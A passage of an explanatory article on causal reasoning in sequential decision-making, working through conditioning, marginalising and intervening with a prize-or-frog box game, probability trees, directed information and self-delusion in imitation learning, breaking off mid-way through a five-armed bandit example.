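# Causal reasoning in sequential decisions: conditioning, marginalising and intervening over interaction sequences

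## What is an interaction sequence, and what does a complete causal model of one contain?

Causal reasoning in sequential decisions is the study of how an agent should form beliefs and choose actions when it acts many times in a row and its own actions are part of the record it learns from. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a driver, a robot arm or a program that answers questions. Its environment is everything that responds to it. The field uses probability theory for its calculations. Its notion of cause comes mostly from work that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others published from the 1990s on, though part of the idea appeared in game theory half a century earlier.

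An interaction sequence is the record a1, o1, a2, o2, ... of an agent and its environment taking turns. In each round, the agent issues an action (a) and the environment returns an observation (o). A driver's actions are movements of the wheel and pedals, and the observations are what the road looks like a moment later. In a conversation, a language model's actions are the words it produces, and its observations are the words the user types. The history is the part of the sequence that already exists at a given moment. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history, or the probabilities of the possible next actions if the agent randomises.

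### Joint and conditional probability

A joint probability is the probability that several things happen together. Suppose that on a given day the probability of rain and a low barometer reading is 3/8, sunshine and a high reading 3/8, rain and a high reading 1/8, and sunshine and a low reading 1/8. The probability of a low reading, whatever the weather, is then 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2.

A conditional probability is a share. Of all the days with a low reading, the share with rain is 3/8 divided by 1/2, or 3/4, which one writes as P(rain | low) = 3/4 and reads as "the probability of rain given a low reading". Bayes' rule turns such a statement round:

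P(rain | low) = P(low | rain) × P(rain) / P(low)

Suppose someone in a windowless room thinks the probability of rain is 1/2, then sees a low reading on a barometer. If low readings are three times as likely on rainy days as on sunny ones, Bayes' rule raises the probability of rain to 3/4. The probability before seeing the evidence is called the prior, and the probability afterwards is called the posterior. In general, how much a hypothesis gains or loses probability depends on how probable it made the observation.

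The joint probability of a whole sequence is the product of the conditional probabilities of each entry given the entries before it: P(a1) × P(o1 | a1) × P(a2 | a1, o1), and so on to the end. This "chain rule" holds for any distribution and any ordering of the variables.

### Coupling an agent with an environment

The question is then where the factors in that product come from. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, build them out of two systems, an agent P and an environment Q. Each of the two is a full probability distribution over interaction sequences, with conditional probabilities for actions and for observations alike. In the agent P, the probabilities of actions are its policy and the probabilities of observations are its forecasts. In the environment Q the roles are the other way round. Coupling the two produces an interaction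 system, whose distribution G takes the actions from the agent and the observations from the environment:

G(a_t | past) = P(a_t | past)

G(o_t | past, a_t) = Q(o_t | past, a_t)

Here t is the number of the round and "past" stands for the history before it. G describes what really happens, and the agent's forecasts affect G only through its policy. If the agent pushes a lever with probability 0.8, and the environment releases a pellet after a push with probability 0.3, then "push, pellet" has probability 0.24, even if the agent forecast a pellet with probability 0.9. Ortega and Braun call an environment "known" when the agent's forecasts match Q for every possible history.

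This construction is standard. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses the same one, with a numerical reward attached to every observation and some probability that the environment returns nothing more and the interaction ends. Ortega and Braun's version is less standard in that actions, like observations, are random variables. Decision theory usually gives probabilities only to observations and treats the action as something the decision-maker chooses. Once an action has a probability that depends on something else, the action can be evidence about that other thing, which is where most of the difficulties in this subject begin.

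### The mechanisms behind the sequence

Often some quantity shapes the whole sequence without ever appearing in it. It may be the task that the agent faces, or the intention of the person whose behaviour someone recorded. Such a quantity is a latent variable, and its usual symbol is θ (theta). With θ included, the joint distribution over T rounds becomes

P(θ, a1, o1, ..., aT, oT) = P(θ) × ∏ P(a_t | θ, past) × P(o_t | θ, past, a_t)

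where the sign ∏ means that one multiplies the two factors after it for every round from 1 to T. This is the causal factorisation, and each factor in it is a mechanism: the conditional probability by which a variable actually comes about from its causes. P(θ) is the way nature, or a designer, picks the task. P(a_t | θ, past) is the way in which whoever produced the actions picked them, and θ stands behind the bar because that person may well have known the task. P(o_t | θ, past, a_t) is the environment's response to an action in that task.

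The formula assumes that the task comes first and that every later entry depends only on what precedes it. It also simplifies by using a single θ, fixed at the start. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) has nature draw a new latent variable in each round, which gives the sequence θ1, a1, o1, θ2, a2, o2 and so on.

The causal factorisation is mathematically an application of the chain rule, but calling it causal adds the claim that each factor describes a mechanism that helps generate the sequence. The probabilities alone cannot establish this, because the chain rule also allows a factorisation that starts with the last observation and works backwards to θ. Its product is the same, although no real process generates a sequence in that order.

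Ortega (2014), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, illustrates this with an extraterrestrial visitor who notices that the weather and a barometer go together and wonders which controls the other. If the weather comes first, nature picks rain or sunshine with probability 1/2 each, and the barometer then gives the matching reading with probability 3/4. If the barometer comes first, it reads low or high with probability 1/2 each, and the weather then matches the reading with probability 3/4. Both models give the probabilities in the earlier table, 3/8 for each matching pair and 1/8 for each mismatched pair, so the visitor could not learn which is true from observation alone. Forcing the barometer to a low reading by hand would help distinguish them, since the probability of rain would stay at 1/2 under the weather-first model and rise to 3/4 under the barometer-first model.

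Even an exact table of frequencies is not a causal model, because two causal models can represent the same joint distribution and still give different answers when someone intervenes to set a variable. Ortega and Braun describe such models as telling different stories. In an interaction sequence, time order determines much of the causal structure, since an action in round 1 cannot depend on an observation in round 2. But time order does not reveal latent variables. If a certain observation tends to follow a certain action, the action may have caused it, or something unseen may have influenced both, and the order of entries in the record is the same in either case.

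### The prize-or-frog game

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues use a game small enough to work through with numbers. There are two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who has learned where the prize is opens a box, revealing its contents. The latent variable θ is the number of the box with the prize, the action a is the number of the box the expert opens, and the observation o is "prize" or "frog".

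In their version the expert never errs. They remark that the argument also goes through with a fallible expert, and an expert who picks the right box 90% of the time is more convenient to calculate with. If the expert were infallible, "box 1 opened, frog found" would have probability zero, and Bayes' rule would call for a division by zero as soon as somebody asked what to believe after it. With the fallible expert, every combination of an opened box and a finding can occur. The mechanisms are these:

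- P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 0.5.
- P(a | θ) = 0.9 if a is the box with the prize, and 0.1 if it is the other one.
- P(o = prize | θ, a) = 1 if a is the box with the prize, and 0 otherwise.

There are two common ways to draw such a model. The first is a causal graph, in which every variable is a node and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The game has three nodes, θ, a and o, and three arrows. One arrow runs from θ to a, because the expert's action depends on where the prize is. The other two run from θ and a to o, because the outcome depends on where the prize is and which box is open. Since θ has arrows into both the action and the outcome, it is a confounder, a common cause of the two. A second round would add nodes for a2 and o2, with arrows from θ and from any earlier variables that directly affect them.

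A probability tree shows the same game as a set of branching paths. Genewein, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees*, define it as a set of nodes, each a possible state of the process, joined by transitions that carry probabilities. The order of branching is the causal order. Here the root splits on the location of the prize, each of the two resulting nodes splits on the box opened, and the contents follow. The probability of a complete path is the product of the probabilities along it. Leaving out the paths that cannot happen, there are four:

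| Prize in | Box opened | Found | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Box 1 | Prize | 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 |
| Box 1 | Box 2 | Frog | 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 |
| Box 2 | Box 1 | Frog | 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 |
| Box 2 | Box 2 | Prize | 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 |

A tree grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Twenty rounds with two possible actions, two possible observations and a two-valued θ make 2^41 paths, about two trillion, while the graph needs 41 nodes. The graph is more compact overall only if many arrows are missing. If every entry depends on the entire past, the probability tables behind the nodes become as large as the tree. However, a tree can represent things that a causal graph cannot. Genewein and colleagues give an example in which Y causes Z if a third variable X is 0, and Z causes Y if X is 1. The case of the extraterrestrial visitor is similar. A tree can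 branch first on whether the weather affects the barometer or the barometer affects the weather, and then order the two accordingly, whereas in a single graph the arrow between them has to point one way.

### Hiding the latent variable

Suppose a newcomer who does not know where the prize is replaces the expert. The tree has the same nodes as before, but two of them, "prize in box 1" and "prize in box 2", look alike to the newcomer. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding work of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern grouped the situations that a player cannot tell apart into an information set. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Information set*, the player has to choose one alternative for all the positions in the set. The expert's mechanism chooses box 1 with probability 0.9 at one node and 0.1 at the other. The newcomer cannot follow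 this mechanism because they have to make one choice for both nodes.

An interaction sequence has one information set for each history at which the agent has to act, containing every node that shares that history and differs only in what is latent. Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Synchronic information, knowledge and common knowledge in extensive games*, study games with two properties. The first, which comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition, is that all nodes in an information set are the same number of moves from the start, so a player always knows what stage the game has reached. The second is perfect recall, meaning that players forget neither their own choices nor anything they once knew. Both properties hold for an agent whose policy takes the full history as input. Such an agent is uncertain only about θ, and observations can reduce that uncertainty. In the prize-or-frog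 game, opening one box is enough to determine θ. In a noisier task, both values of θ may stay possible for a long time, with unequal weights.

Hiding a variable can change what happens as well as what somebody believes. In an example from Ortega, a coin toss decides whether to swap two urns that stand side by side. A player then keeps one urn and discards the other, keeping the right-hand urn with probability 3/4 after a swap and 1/4 otherwise. If the player sees the swap, "swapped, right-hand urn kept" has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If the swap takes place in secret, the player cannot apply either rule and, on Ortega's proposal, uses their average, which is 1/2. The same event then has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The process has a different distribution even though the story and the written instructions are the same. Similarly, a newcomer who averages the expert's odds finds the prize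 half the time, while the expert finds it nine times in ten.

Ortega says that with information sets "players' moves are interventions", and is surprised that people so rarely acknowledge the connection. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues also credit von Neumann with an acute awareness of the causal problem. These readings rely on hindsight. Information sets restrict what a player's choice can depend on, which is half of the modern idea. The other half, explicitly replacing one mechanism while leaving the others alone, came with the causal literature decades later.

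A complete causal model consists of all the mechanisms, including the one for θ and those in which θ is a cause. Deleting the first column of the table above shows how much depends on θ. The remaining record gives a probability of 0.45 for box 1 with a prize, 0.05 for box 1 with a frog, and the same two figures for box 2. These probabilities fit the game with the expert, but they fit equally well a game in which a player chooses a box at random and, before it is opened, a host secretly puts the prize in it nine times out of ten. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues consider a reversal of this kind, in which the action comes causally before the location of the prize, so the choice of box affects where the prize is. A newcomer who picks a box at random has a 50% chance of the prize in the expert's game and a 90% chance in the host's, and the shortened record gives no reason to prefer either figure.

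## How are conditioning, marginalising and intervening carried out?

Conditioning, or "seeing", updates a model on the fact that something happened. Marginalising sums out a variable, leaving only the others. Intervening, or "doing", forces a variable to take a value, written do(a). In the prize-or-frog game with an expert who is right 90% of the time, all three take only simple arithmetic on the four possible paths.

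### Conditioning and marginalising

The formula for conditioning is the ordinary definition of conditional probability:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose someone watches the expert open box 1 but cannot yet see what is inside. Two of the four paths are still possible. On one, with probability 0.45, the prize is in box 1. On the other, with probability 0.05, it is in box 2 and the expert has made a mistake. Together they have probability 0.5, so

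P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

The probability that the open box contains the prize is also 0.9, since the expert finds it on the first path and not on the second. The onlooker has learned something about the prize's location from the choice of box alone. This inference is sound because the expert knew the location and the choice depended on it.

Marginalising means adding up the joint probability over every value of the unwanted variable. Without θ, the game becomes

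P(a, o) = Σ_θ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where Σ_θ means "add up over all values of θ". Summing out o as well leaves the probability that the expert opens box 1, which is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Both operations need only the joint distribution. An intervention also needs the causal factorisation.

### Intervening

Ortega and Braun define an intervention as a replacement within the causal factorisation. One takes out the conditional probability of the variable and puts in a distribution that gives the chosen value probability 1. A factor of 1 has no effect on a product, so it comes to the same thing to delete the variable's factor and write the chosen value wherever the variable appears in the other factors. The result is the truncated factorisation. The full model of the game is P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a), and under an intervention on a it becomes

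P(θ, o | do(a)) = P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

With a = 1, this gives probability 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to both "prize in box 1, prize found" and "prize in box 2, frog found". Summing out o gives P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 0.5, and summing out θ gives a probability of 0.5 for finding the prize. Opening box 1 on someone's instructions, or on a whim, provides no evidence about where the prize is.

Conditioning and intervening divide the path probabilities by different quantities. Both start from the two paths with a = 1, which have probabilities 0.45 and 0.05. Conditioning divides both probabilities by the overall probability P(a = 1) = 0.5, so their ratio stays nine to one. Intervening divides each path's probability by its own factor P(a = 1 | θ), which is 0.9 on the first path and 0.1 on the second, so both become 0.5.

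The person acting need not have settled on box 1 in advance. Ortega and colleagues define do(a) slightly more loosely, as replacing P(a | θ) by any distribution Q(a) that does not depend on θ. If a newcomer tosses a coin and it comes up "box 1", Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | do(a)) = Q(a) × P(θ) / Σ_θ' Q(a) × P(θ') = P(θ)

where θ' runs over the possible values of θ. Q(a) cancels, so a fair coin, a loaded coin and a firm decision all leave the same belief about the prize.

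Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, gives the general procedure for a system in which each variable depends on some of the earlier ones and on its own independent noise. One removes the mechanism of every variable that the intervention sets, substitutes the chosen values everywhere else, multiplies the remaining factors, and only then sums out the variables that are not of interest. He proves that intervening never changes the distribution of variables that are not descendants of the ones set, where descendants are the variables reached by following the arrows forwards. In his example, a sender encodes a message, a noisy channel transmits it and a receiver decodes it. The statistical dependence between the message and the decoded text is symmetrical, but setting the message changes the decoded text, while setting the decoded text does not change the message.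 In the prize-or-frog game, θ is not a descendant of a, so setting a leaves the probability of θ at 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues stress that the result of an intervention depends on the causal order. In the game where a host places the prize after the player chooses, the factorisation is P(a) × P(θ | a) × P(o | θ, a). Intervening on a deletes P(a) but keeps P(θ | a), so a newcomer's chance of the prize is 0.9.

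### Histories that mix seeing and doing

A real history contains both observations and the agent's own actions. Ortega and Braun describe a statistician who is modelling a series of numbers. She observes the first number, x1, and updates her beliefs about the parameters θ. She then draws a second number, x2, from her own model. Since x2 only reflects what she already believes, she should not update on it. The source then uses x2 to produce a third number, x3. She can learn from x3, but she has to take into account the x2 she supplied. She therefore leaves the factor P(x2 | x1, θ) out of her calculation but still conditions on x2 in P(x3 | x1, x2, θ).

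The same thing happens with every action in an interaction sequence. Intervening on all the actions up to round t deletes all their factors, which leaves P(θ) multiplied by one observation factor per round. Conditioning on the observations then gives a posterior that one can update round by round:

P(θ | do(a_1:t), o_1:t) ∝ P(o_t | θ, past, a_t) × P(θ | do(a_1:t−1), o_1:t−1)

a_1:t is short for a1, ..., at, and ∝ means "proportional to". To get the posterior, one computes the right-hand side for each value of θ and divides by the total. The formula includes the likelihood of the observation, which is its probability under each value of θ, but not the likelihood of the action. If nature draws a new latent variable in every round, Ortega and colleagues' version has one more factor for the new draw. The Bayesian control rule uses this posterior to choose the next action.

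Opening a box reveals everything at once, so a variant of the game in which players may only shake the boxes is a more useful example. A prize rattles on 80% of shakes and a frog on 40%. An expert who knows where the prize is shakes the right box with probability 0.9 in each round, independently of earlier rounds. In the first round, somebody shakes box 1 and it rattles. In the second round, somebody shakes box 1 again and it is silent.

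If the agent did all the shaking itself, the rattle takes the probability of θ = 1 from 1/2 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3. The silence has probability 0.2 if box 1 contains the prize and 0.6 if it contains the frog, which brings the probability down to 0.4. The posterior is different if an expert did some of the shaking, because the expert's choices are evidence:

| Who shook box 1 | Weight for θ = 1 | Weight for θ = 2 | P(θ = 1) |
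|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, both times | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.40 |
| The expert first, then the agent | 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 | 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.012 | 0.86 |
| The expert, both times | 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0648 | 0.12 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0012 | 0.98 |

The record is the same in all three rows (box 1, rattle, box 1, silence), but the right belief about the prize ranges from 40% to 98% depending on who chose the box. A record used for inference must therefore show where each entry came from. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol and its intervened version as two different symbols. For three entries with two possible values each, this gives 4^3 = 64 possible pasts to tell apart, instead of 8 with a plain record.

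### The same operations on a probability tree

Genewein and colleagues give algorithms for these operations that work on any finite probability tree and any event built from statements about the variables using "not", "and" and "or". The algorithms also handle events about order, such as "Y = 1 came before Z = 0". They rely on two sets of nodes, the min-cut and the critical set.

A cut is a collection of nodes such that every complete path goes through exactly one of them. The min-cut of an event is the smallest cut that determines whether the event occurs. It consists of a true set, the nodes at which the event becomes certain, and a false set, the nodes at which it becomes impossible. In the prize-or-frog tree, opening a box determines whether a = 1, so the min-cut of this event has four nodes. The two "box 1 opened" nodes, one for each location of the prize, form the true set, and the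 two "box 2 opened" nodes form the false set. The nodes for the box's contents come later, so they are not in the min-cut. The probability of the event is the sum of the probabilities of the nodes in the true set, 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

The critical set contains the parents of the nodes in the false set. The next step from a critical node can rule the event out, so an intervention has to act at these nodes to make sure the event happens. The critical nodes for a = 1 are "prize in box 1" and "prize in box 2", and the only critical node for θ = 1 is the root.

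To condition on a = 1, the algorithm follows each branch down to the min-cut. There it returns the node's probability if the node is in the true set and zero if it is in the false set. On the way back up, it rescales the transitions at every node it passes to add up to one. The node "prize in box 1" receives 0.45 from below and the node "prize in box 2" receives 0.05. Both now lead to a = 1 with certainty. At the root, the algorithm rescales the two totals to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Because the rescaling reaches back to the root, an action becomes evidence about something that came before it.

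An intervention changes only the transitions that leave the critical nodes. At "prize in box 1" the probability of opening box 1 rises from 0.9 to 1, and at "prize in box 2" it rises from 0.1 to 1. The algorithm passes no totals back up the tree, so the probabilities at the root stay at 0.5 and 0.5. Both algorithms go down the tree and back up once, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms do not exploit independencies that could save much of this computation.

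*Active learning of causal probability trees* (Herlau, 2022) applies the idea to learning a tree from data. Herlau's method estimates the transition probabilities at a node by counting how often the process took each branch, leaving out the cases in which an intervention forced the choice. If an experimenter tells ten people to open box 1, those ten openings give no evidence about how experts choose, but what the people found in the boxes still counts.

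Intervening on events is more general than setting a variable to a value. For example, the critical nodes of the event "the box opened is the box with the prize" are again the two locations, but making the event happen requires opening box 1 at one node and box 2 at the other. Genewein and colleagues call such an intervention a context-dependent "recipe". It is a valid operation on the tree, but a newcomer could not carry it out, because the two critical nodes lie in the same information set and the newcomer must act the same way at both. An algorithm that searches for interventions that would bring about a desired event can therefore return one that the agent cannot perform.

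An intervention on an event need not cut the link between θ and the action. Suppose there are three boxes, and an expert opens the one with the prize with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If box 3 is ruled out, the algorithm rescales the remaining probabilities. When the prize is in box 1, the expert then opens box 1 with probability 8/9 and box 2 with probability 1/9. The expert's choice between the two boxes still depends on where the prize is, so an observer can learn from it.

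### Why the order of operations matters

Swapping the order of two conditionings doesn't change the result, nor does swapping two interventions, but swapping a conditioning and an intervention may. Suppose an agent first does a = 1 and then sees the prize. The intervention leaves two paths, "prize in box 1, prize found" and "prize in box 2, frog found", each with probability 0.5. Seeing the prize rules out the second path, so θ = 1 is certain.

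Suppose somebody first learns that a prize turned up, without learning which box it came from, and then imposes a = 1 on the model. Learning this leaves only the two paths on which the expert was right. They are equally probable, so P(θ = 1) is 0.5. Imposing a = 1 changes only what happens below the location of the prize, so P(θ = 1) stays at 0.5.

The second calculation also gives an odd result, because with probability 0.5 the prize is in box 2 while box 1 is open, and it is unclear what box 1 should contain. Conditioning on finding the prize required dividing zero by zero at that node, because the prize is never found there. In such cases, Genewein and colleagues spread the probability evenly over the branches that make the event true. If the tree has a branch for finding the prize in box 1, that branch gets all the probability, and the model then shows a prize in box 1 even though the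 prize is in box 2. They say the convention is arbitrary and chosen for simplicity.

Their own example avoids impossible events, using their tree in which Y affects Z only if X = 0. Setting Y to 1 and then observing Z = 0 gives X = 0 a probability of 5/8. Observing Z = 0 first and then setting Y to 1 gives 3/5. The results differ because setting Y to 1 changes the chance of Z = 0 only in the X = 0 half of the tree. Someone who observes Z after the intervention must use the changed chance to update the probability of X = 0. If the observation comes first, the original chance applies, and the later intervention does not change the probability of X = 0.

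For an agent acting over time, the right order is usually obvious. The agent acts and then observes the result, so each intervention is in place before the agent conditions on anything that depends on it. The expression P(θ | do(a), o) is read in the same order, with the intervention on a before the conditioning on o. If an observation came before an action, the two operations can be done in either order, because forcing a2 does not change the probability of o1. Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody knew a general rule for when conditioning and intervening commute.

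Marginalising can also come too early. If one sums θ out of the game first, what is left is P(a, o), which factorises as P(a) × P(o | a). Deleting P(a) in order to intervene leaves P(o | a), and the prize appears to have a probability of 0.9 after do(a = 1). The correct figure is 0.5. Written out, the two calculations differ in a single term:

- Summing first, then intervening: Σ_θ P(θ | a) × P(o | θ, a) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
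- Intervening first, then summing: Σ_θ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Summing out θ removes the information needed to correct the error, because P(o | a) already has the expert's knowledge mixed into it. Ortega and colleagues call the process without θ "causally insufficient". Conditioning does not have this problem, because seeing a = 1 gives the prize a probability of 0.9 whether one sums out θ before or after conditioning. A model without its latent variables can therefore perfectly forecast what an expert and an environment will do next and still be wrong about what happens when somebody else acts. Other variables in the record sometimes make it possible to estimate the effect of an intervention without θ, but this requires further assumptions.

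A counterfactual describes what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. Genewein and colleagues compute it by conditioning on the facts, intervening to impose the imagined change, and then restoring everything downstream of the change to its original uncertainty. If the expert opened box 1 and found a frog, the prize must be in box 2. The location of the prize stays fixed in the counterfactual, so opening box 2 would have revealed it. Suppose instead that the prize is known to be in box 1, and that somebody shook box 1 and heard nothing. Would it have rattled if they had shaken box 1 on that same occasion? On the tree, the rattle is downstream of the shaking, so it is drawn afresh and the answer is "yes, with probability 0.8". In a structural causal model, which Pearl uses for counterfactuals, all the randomness comes from background variables that exist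 before anything else happens. The random factors that kept the box silent therefore stay the same, and it would certainly have been silent again. A tree can give the same answer if those factors are drawn first, at the top. No experiment can repeat the same occasion to find out which answer is right, and Genewein and colleagues concede that not every counterfactual statement has clear empirical content.

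### Installing a whole policy

So far each intervention on an action has fixed it at a value. One can also replace the whole mechanism behind the actions by a new policy π. The model becomes

P(θ) × ∏ π(a_t | past) × P(o_t | θ, past, a_t)

The agent's policy π replaces the expert's policy, P(a_t | θ, past), and the other mechanisms stay the same. Fixing an action is the special case in which π gives that action probability 1. Ortega and Braun's coupling of an agent with an environment has the same form. Raginsky makes the corresponding point about his communication line, where replacing the decoder with any other decoder leaves the message unchanged, as does forcing the decoder's output.

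A policy can do better than any fixed list of actions. Suppose the players open boxes again, but the prize stays in the same box for two rounds and each find counts. Any fixed list of two actions finds the prize 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 time on average. The policy "open box 1, then open whichever box is now known to contain the prize" finds it 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 times on average.

In the new model, the likelihood of the agent's actions drops out of the recursion because, for a given history, the factor π(a_t | past) is the same for every value of θ and cancels in the normalisation. The expert's factor depends on θ, so it does not cancel.

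### Causally conditioned probability

Information theorists arrived at much the same separation of actions from observations by a different route. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace it to Hans Marko, who in the 1960s wanted a mathematical account of dialogue and applied his theory to the behaviour of two monkeys. James Massey took up the idea in 1990 to study communication channels with feedback, where the sender learns what has arrived before sending the next symbol. Such a sender might repeat a symbol that the channel garbled, so later inputs contain evidence about earlier outputs without having influenced them.

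Gerhard Kramer introduced a notation for leaving such evidence out. For an interaction sequence, the probability of the observations causally conditioned on the actions is

P(o_1:T || a_1:T) = ∏ P(o_t | o_1:t−1, a_1:t)

The double bar means that each observation is conditioned only on actions up to its own round. In the ordinary conditional probability P(o_1:T | a_1:T), every factor is conditioned on all the actions, including later ones. *On Directed Information and Gambling* (2008) applies the notation to betting, where the first sequence is the winning horses and the second is the tips. A gambler can use only the tips received so far. The notation also allows a delay, so that each entry may depend on the other sequence only up to one or more steps earlier.

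With a delay of one step for the actions, the probability of the whole record splits into two parts:

P(a_1:T, o_1:T) = P(a_1:T || o_1:T−1) × P(o_1:T || a_1:T)

The first part contains all the action factors and the second all the observation factors. Massey had already pointed out this split, according to *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012). If the actions do not influence the observations, and θ does not link them either, the second part reduces to plain P(o_1:T). Causal and ordinary conditioning can appear in the same expression, but *On directed information theory and Granger causality graphs* (2010) notes that they do not commute, much as seeing and doing do not.

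Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, use the split to predict what a decision-maker will do in a world that responds unpredictably. Earlier methods conditioned each decision on the complete sequence of states, as if the person already knew how chance events would turn out. Ziebart and colleagues take the environment's part as given and fit only the policy's part to demonstrations. They pick the most random policy that matches certain averages in the demonstrations. They tested this on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy demonstrations of hovering, each 100 time steps long. An earlier method did badly because it looked for a cost function under which the demonstrated behaviour was optimal, and there was none. In this setting, the controller they derived from their model is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as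 the demonstrations, by the original measure of cost.

Replacing the first part with a new policy is equivalent to the policy intervention above if no unseen θ influences both actions and observations. Raginsky shows that Pearl's interventional distributions coincide with the "directed stochastic kernels" that Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter developed independently for channels with feedback. These kernels are products of the same kind as P(o || a). Raginsky's proof covers systems in which the noise behind each variable is independent of everything earlier, which rules out such a θ.

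Without that condition, the double bar removes only part of the problem. In a two-round example, the prize stays put and the expert errs independently each time. Given that box 1 is opened both times, ordinary conditioning gives a probability of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, of finding the prize both times, because both choices count as evidence before the first box is open. Causal conditioning on the record without θ gives 0.9, because it still uses the first choice, though not the second, to predict the first finding. To get the 0.5 that a newcomer faces, one has to keep θ in the model, as P(θ, o_1:T || a_1:T), and sum it out at the end.

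## How does an agent that conditions on its own actions come to false beliefs?

Self-delusion is the false belief an agent forms when it treats its own action as evidence about a latent variable. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car trained on recordings of human drivers. The drivers had heard the weather forecast and slowed down on icy days, even where they could not see the ice. The car gets no forecast, but in its training data fast driving and ice-free roads went together. If it is going fast, it may conclude that there is no ice and keep going fast.

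The car's inference would be correct if a human were driving. The car applies Bayes' rule properly, and its model may describe human drivers accurately. The mistake comes from using that model to drive in place of a human.

### From predicting an expert to acting as one

Suppose someone has a good model of an expert at work and wants to predict the expert's next action. The right forecast is the conditional probability

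P(a_t+1 | a_1:t, o_1:t)

Ortega and colleagues point out that this forecast has the lowest possible average log-loss, a penalty that grows as the forecaster gives less probability to what happens. The forecast usually improves quickly as the record gets longer. The expert knows θ, so the expert's past actions are evidence about θ, as are the results of those actions.

One can turn the predictor into an agent by drawing an action from the forecast, carrying it out, adding the action and the resulting observation to the history, and repeating. The formula stays the same, but a_1:t now stands for actions that the agent drew without knowing θ. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that such an agent implicitly assumes the expert took every action so far and then handed over control. This assumption is false from the second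 round on, because the history then includes the agent's own actions.

Ortega and Braun show how a reasonable-looking design goal leads to the same mistake. A designer has a suitable expert for each possible task and wants one agent that stays as close as possible to the right expert, whichever task comes up. Ortega and Braun measure closeness by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode symbols from one source with a code made for another. The solution is a Bayesian mixture of the experts that reweights them after every action as well as every observation. The criterion averages over histories that the experts would produce, so the mixture is the best predictor of the experts but is not evaluated on histories it produces itself.

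### The statistician's simulated number

Ortega and Braun describe a statistician who observes a number x1 and then draws x2 from her own model. She avoids the mistake because she never counts x2 as data. In an earlier version of the example, in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009), she simulates a whole data set and learns nothing from that either.

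Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the agent initially thinks both are equally likely. One real toss comes up heads, which raises her probability that the coin is biased towards heads to 0.8. A simulated toss now gives heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she counted a simulated head as evidence, her probability that the coin is biased towards heads would rise to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. A simulated tail would lower it to 0.5.

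Simulating and updating can mislead her even though her belief, averaged over the two outcomes, is still 0.8. If she kept doing it, her belief would fluctuate until it came close to 0 or 1, and she would be practically certain about a coin she had seen land only once. She would settle on the heads-biased coin with probability 0.8 and on the other with probability 0.2, whichever coin was on the table.

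It is hard to express in ordinary probability notation that a number she produced herself tells her nothing about θ. She would like to write P(θ | x1, x2) = P(θ | x1), but the equation is false in her model because x2 depends on θ, so a second number from the source would be informative. The symbol x2 does not show who produced the number. Intervening on x2 solves the problem by giving its value probability 1. An event with probability 1 carries −log2(1) = 0 bits of information, so it does not change her beliefs about θ.

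Ortega and colleagues draw a parallel with the brain, where the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of its commands so that people do not mistake their own movements for outside events. This may be why people cannot tickle themselves.

### One pull of a five-armed bandit

Ortega and colleagues test whether the real observations an agent gets when it acts will correct its false beliefs. They use a five-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. The latent variable θ is the number of the best arm, which is equally likely to be any of the five and stays the same throughout. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows θ pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1.

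An agent that does not know θ now imitates this expert. In the first round it has no reason to prefer any arm. It happens to pull arm 3 and gets no reward. If it conditions on its own pull, the weights are:

- for θ = 3: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03
- for each other value of θ: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

The probability that arm 3 is best is then 0.03 / (0.03 + 4 × 0.015) = 1/3. If the agent treats its pull as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out:

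- for θ = 3: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05
- for each other value of θ: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15

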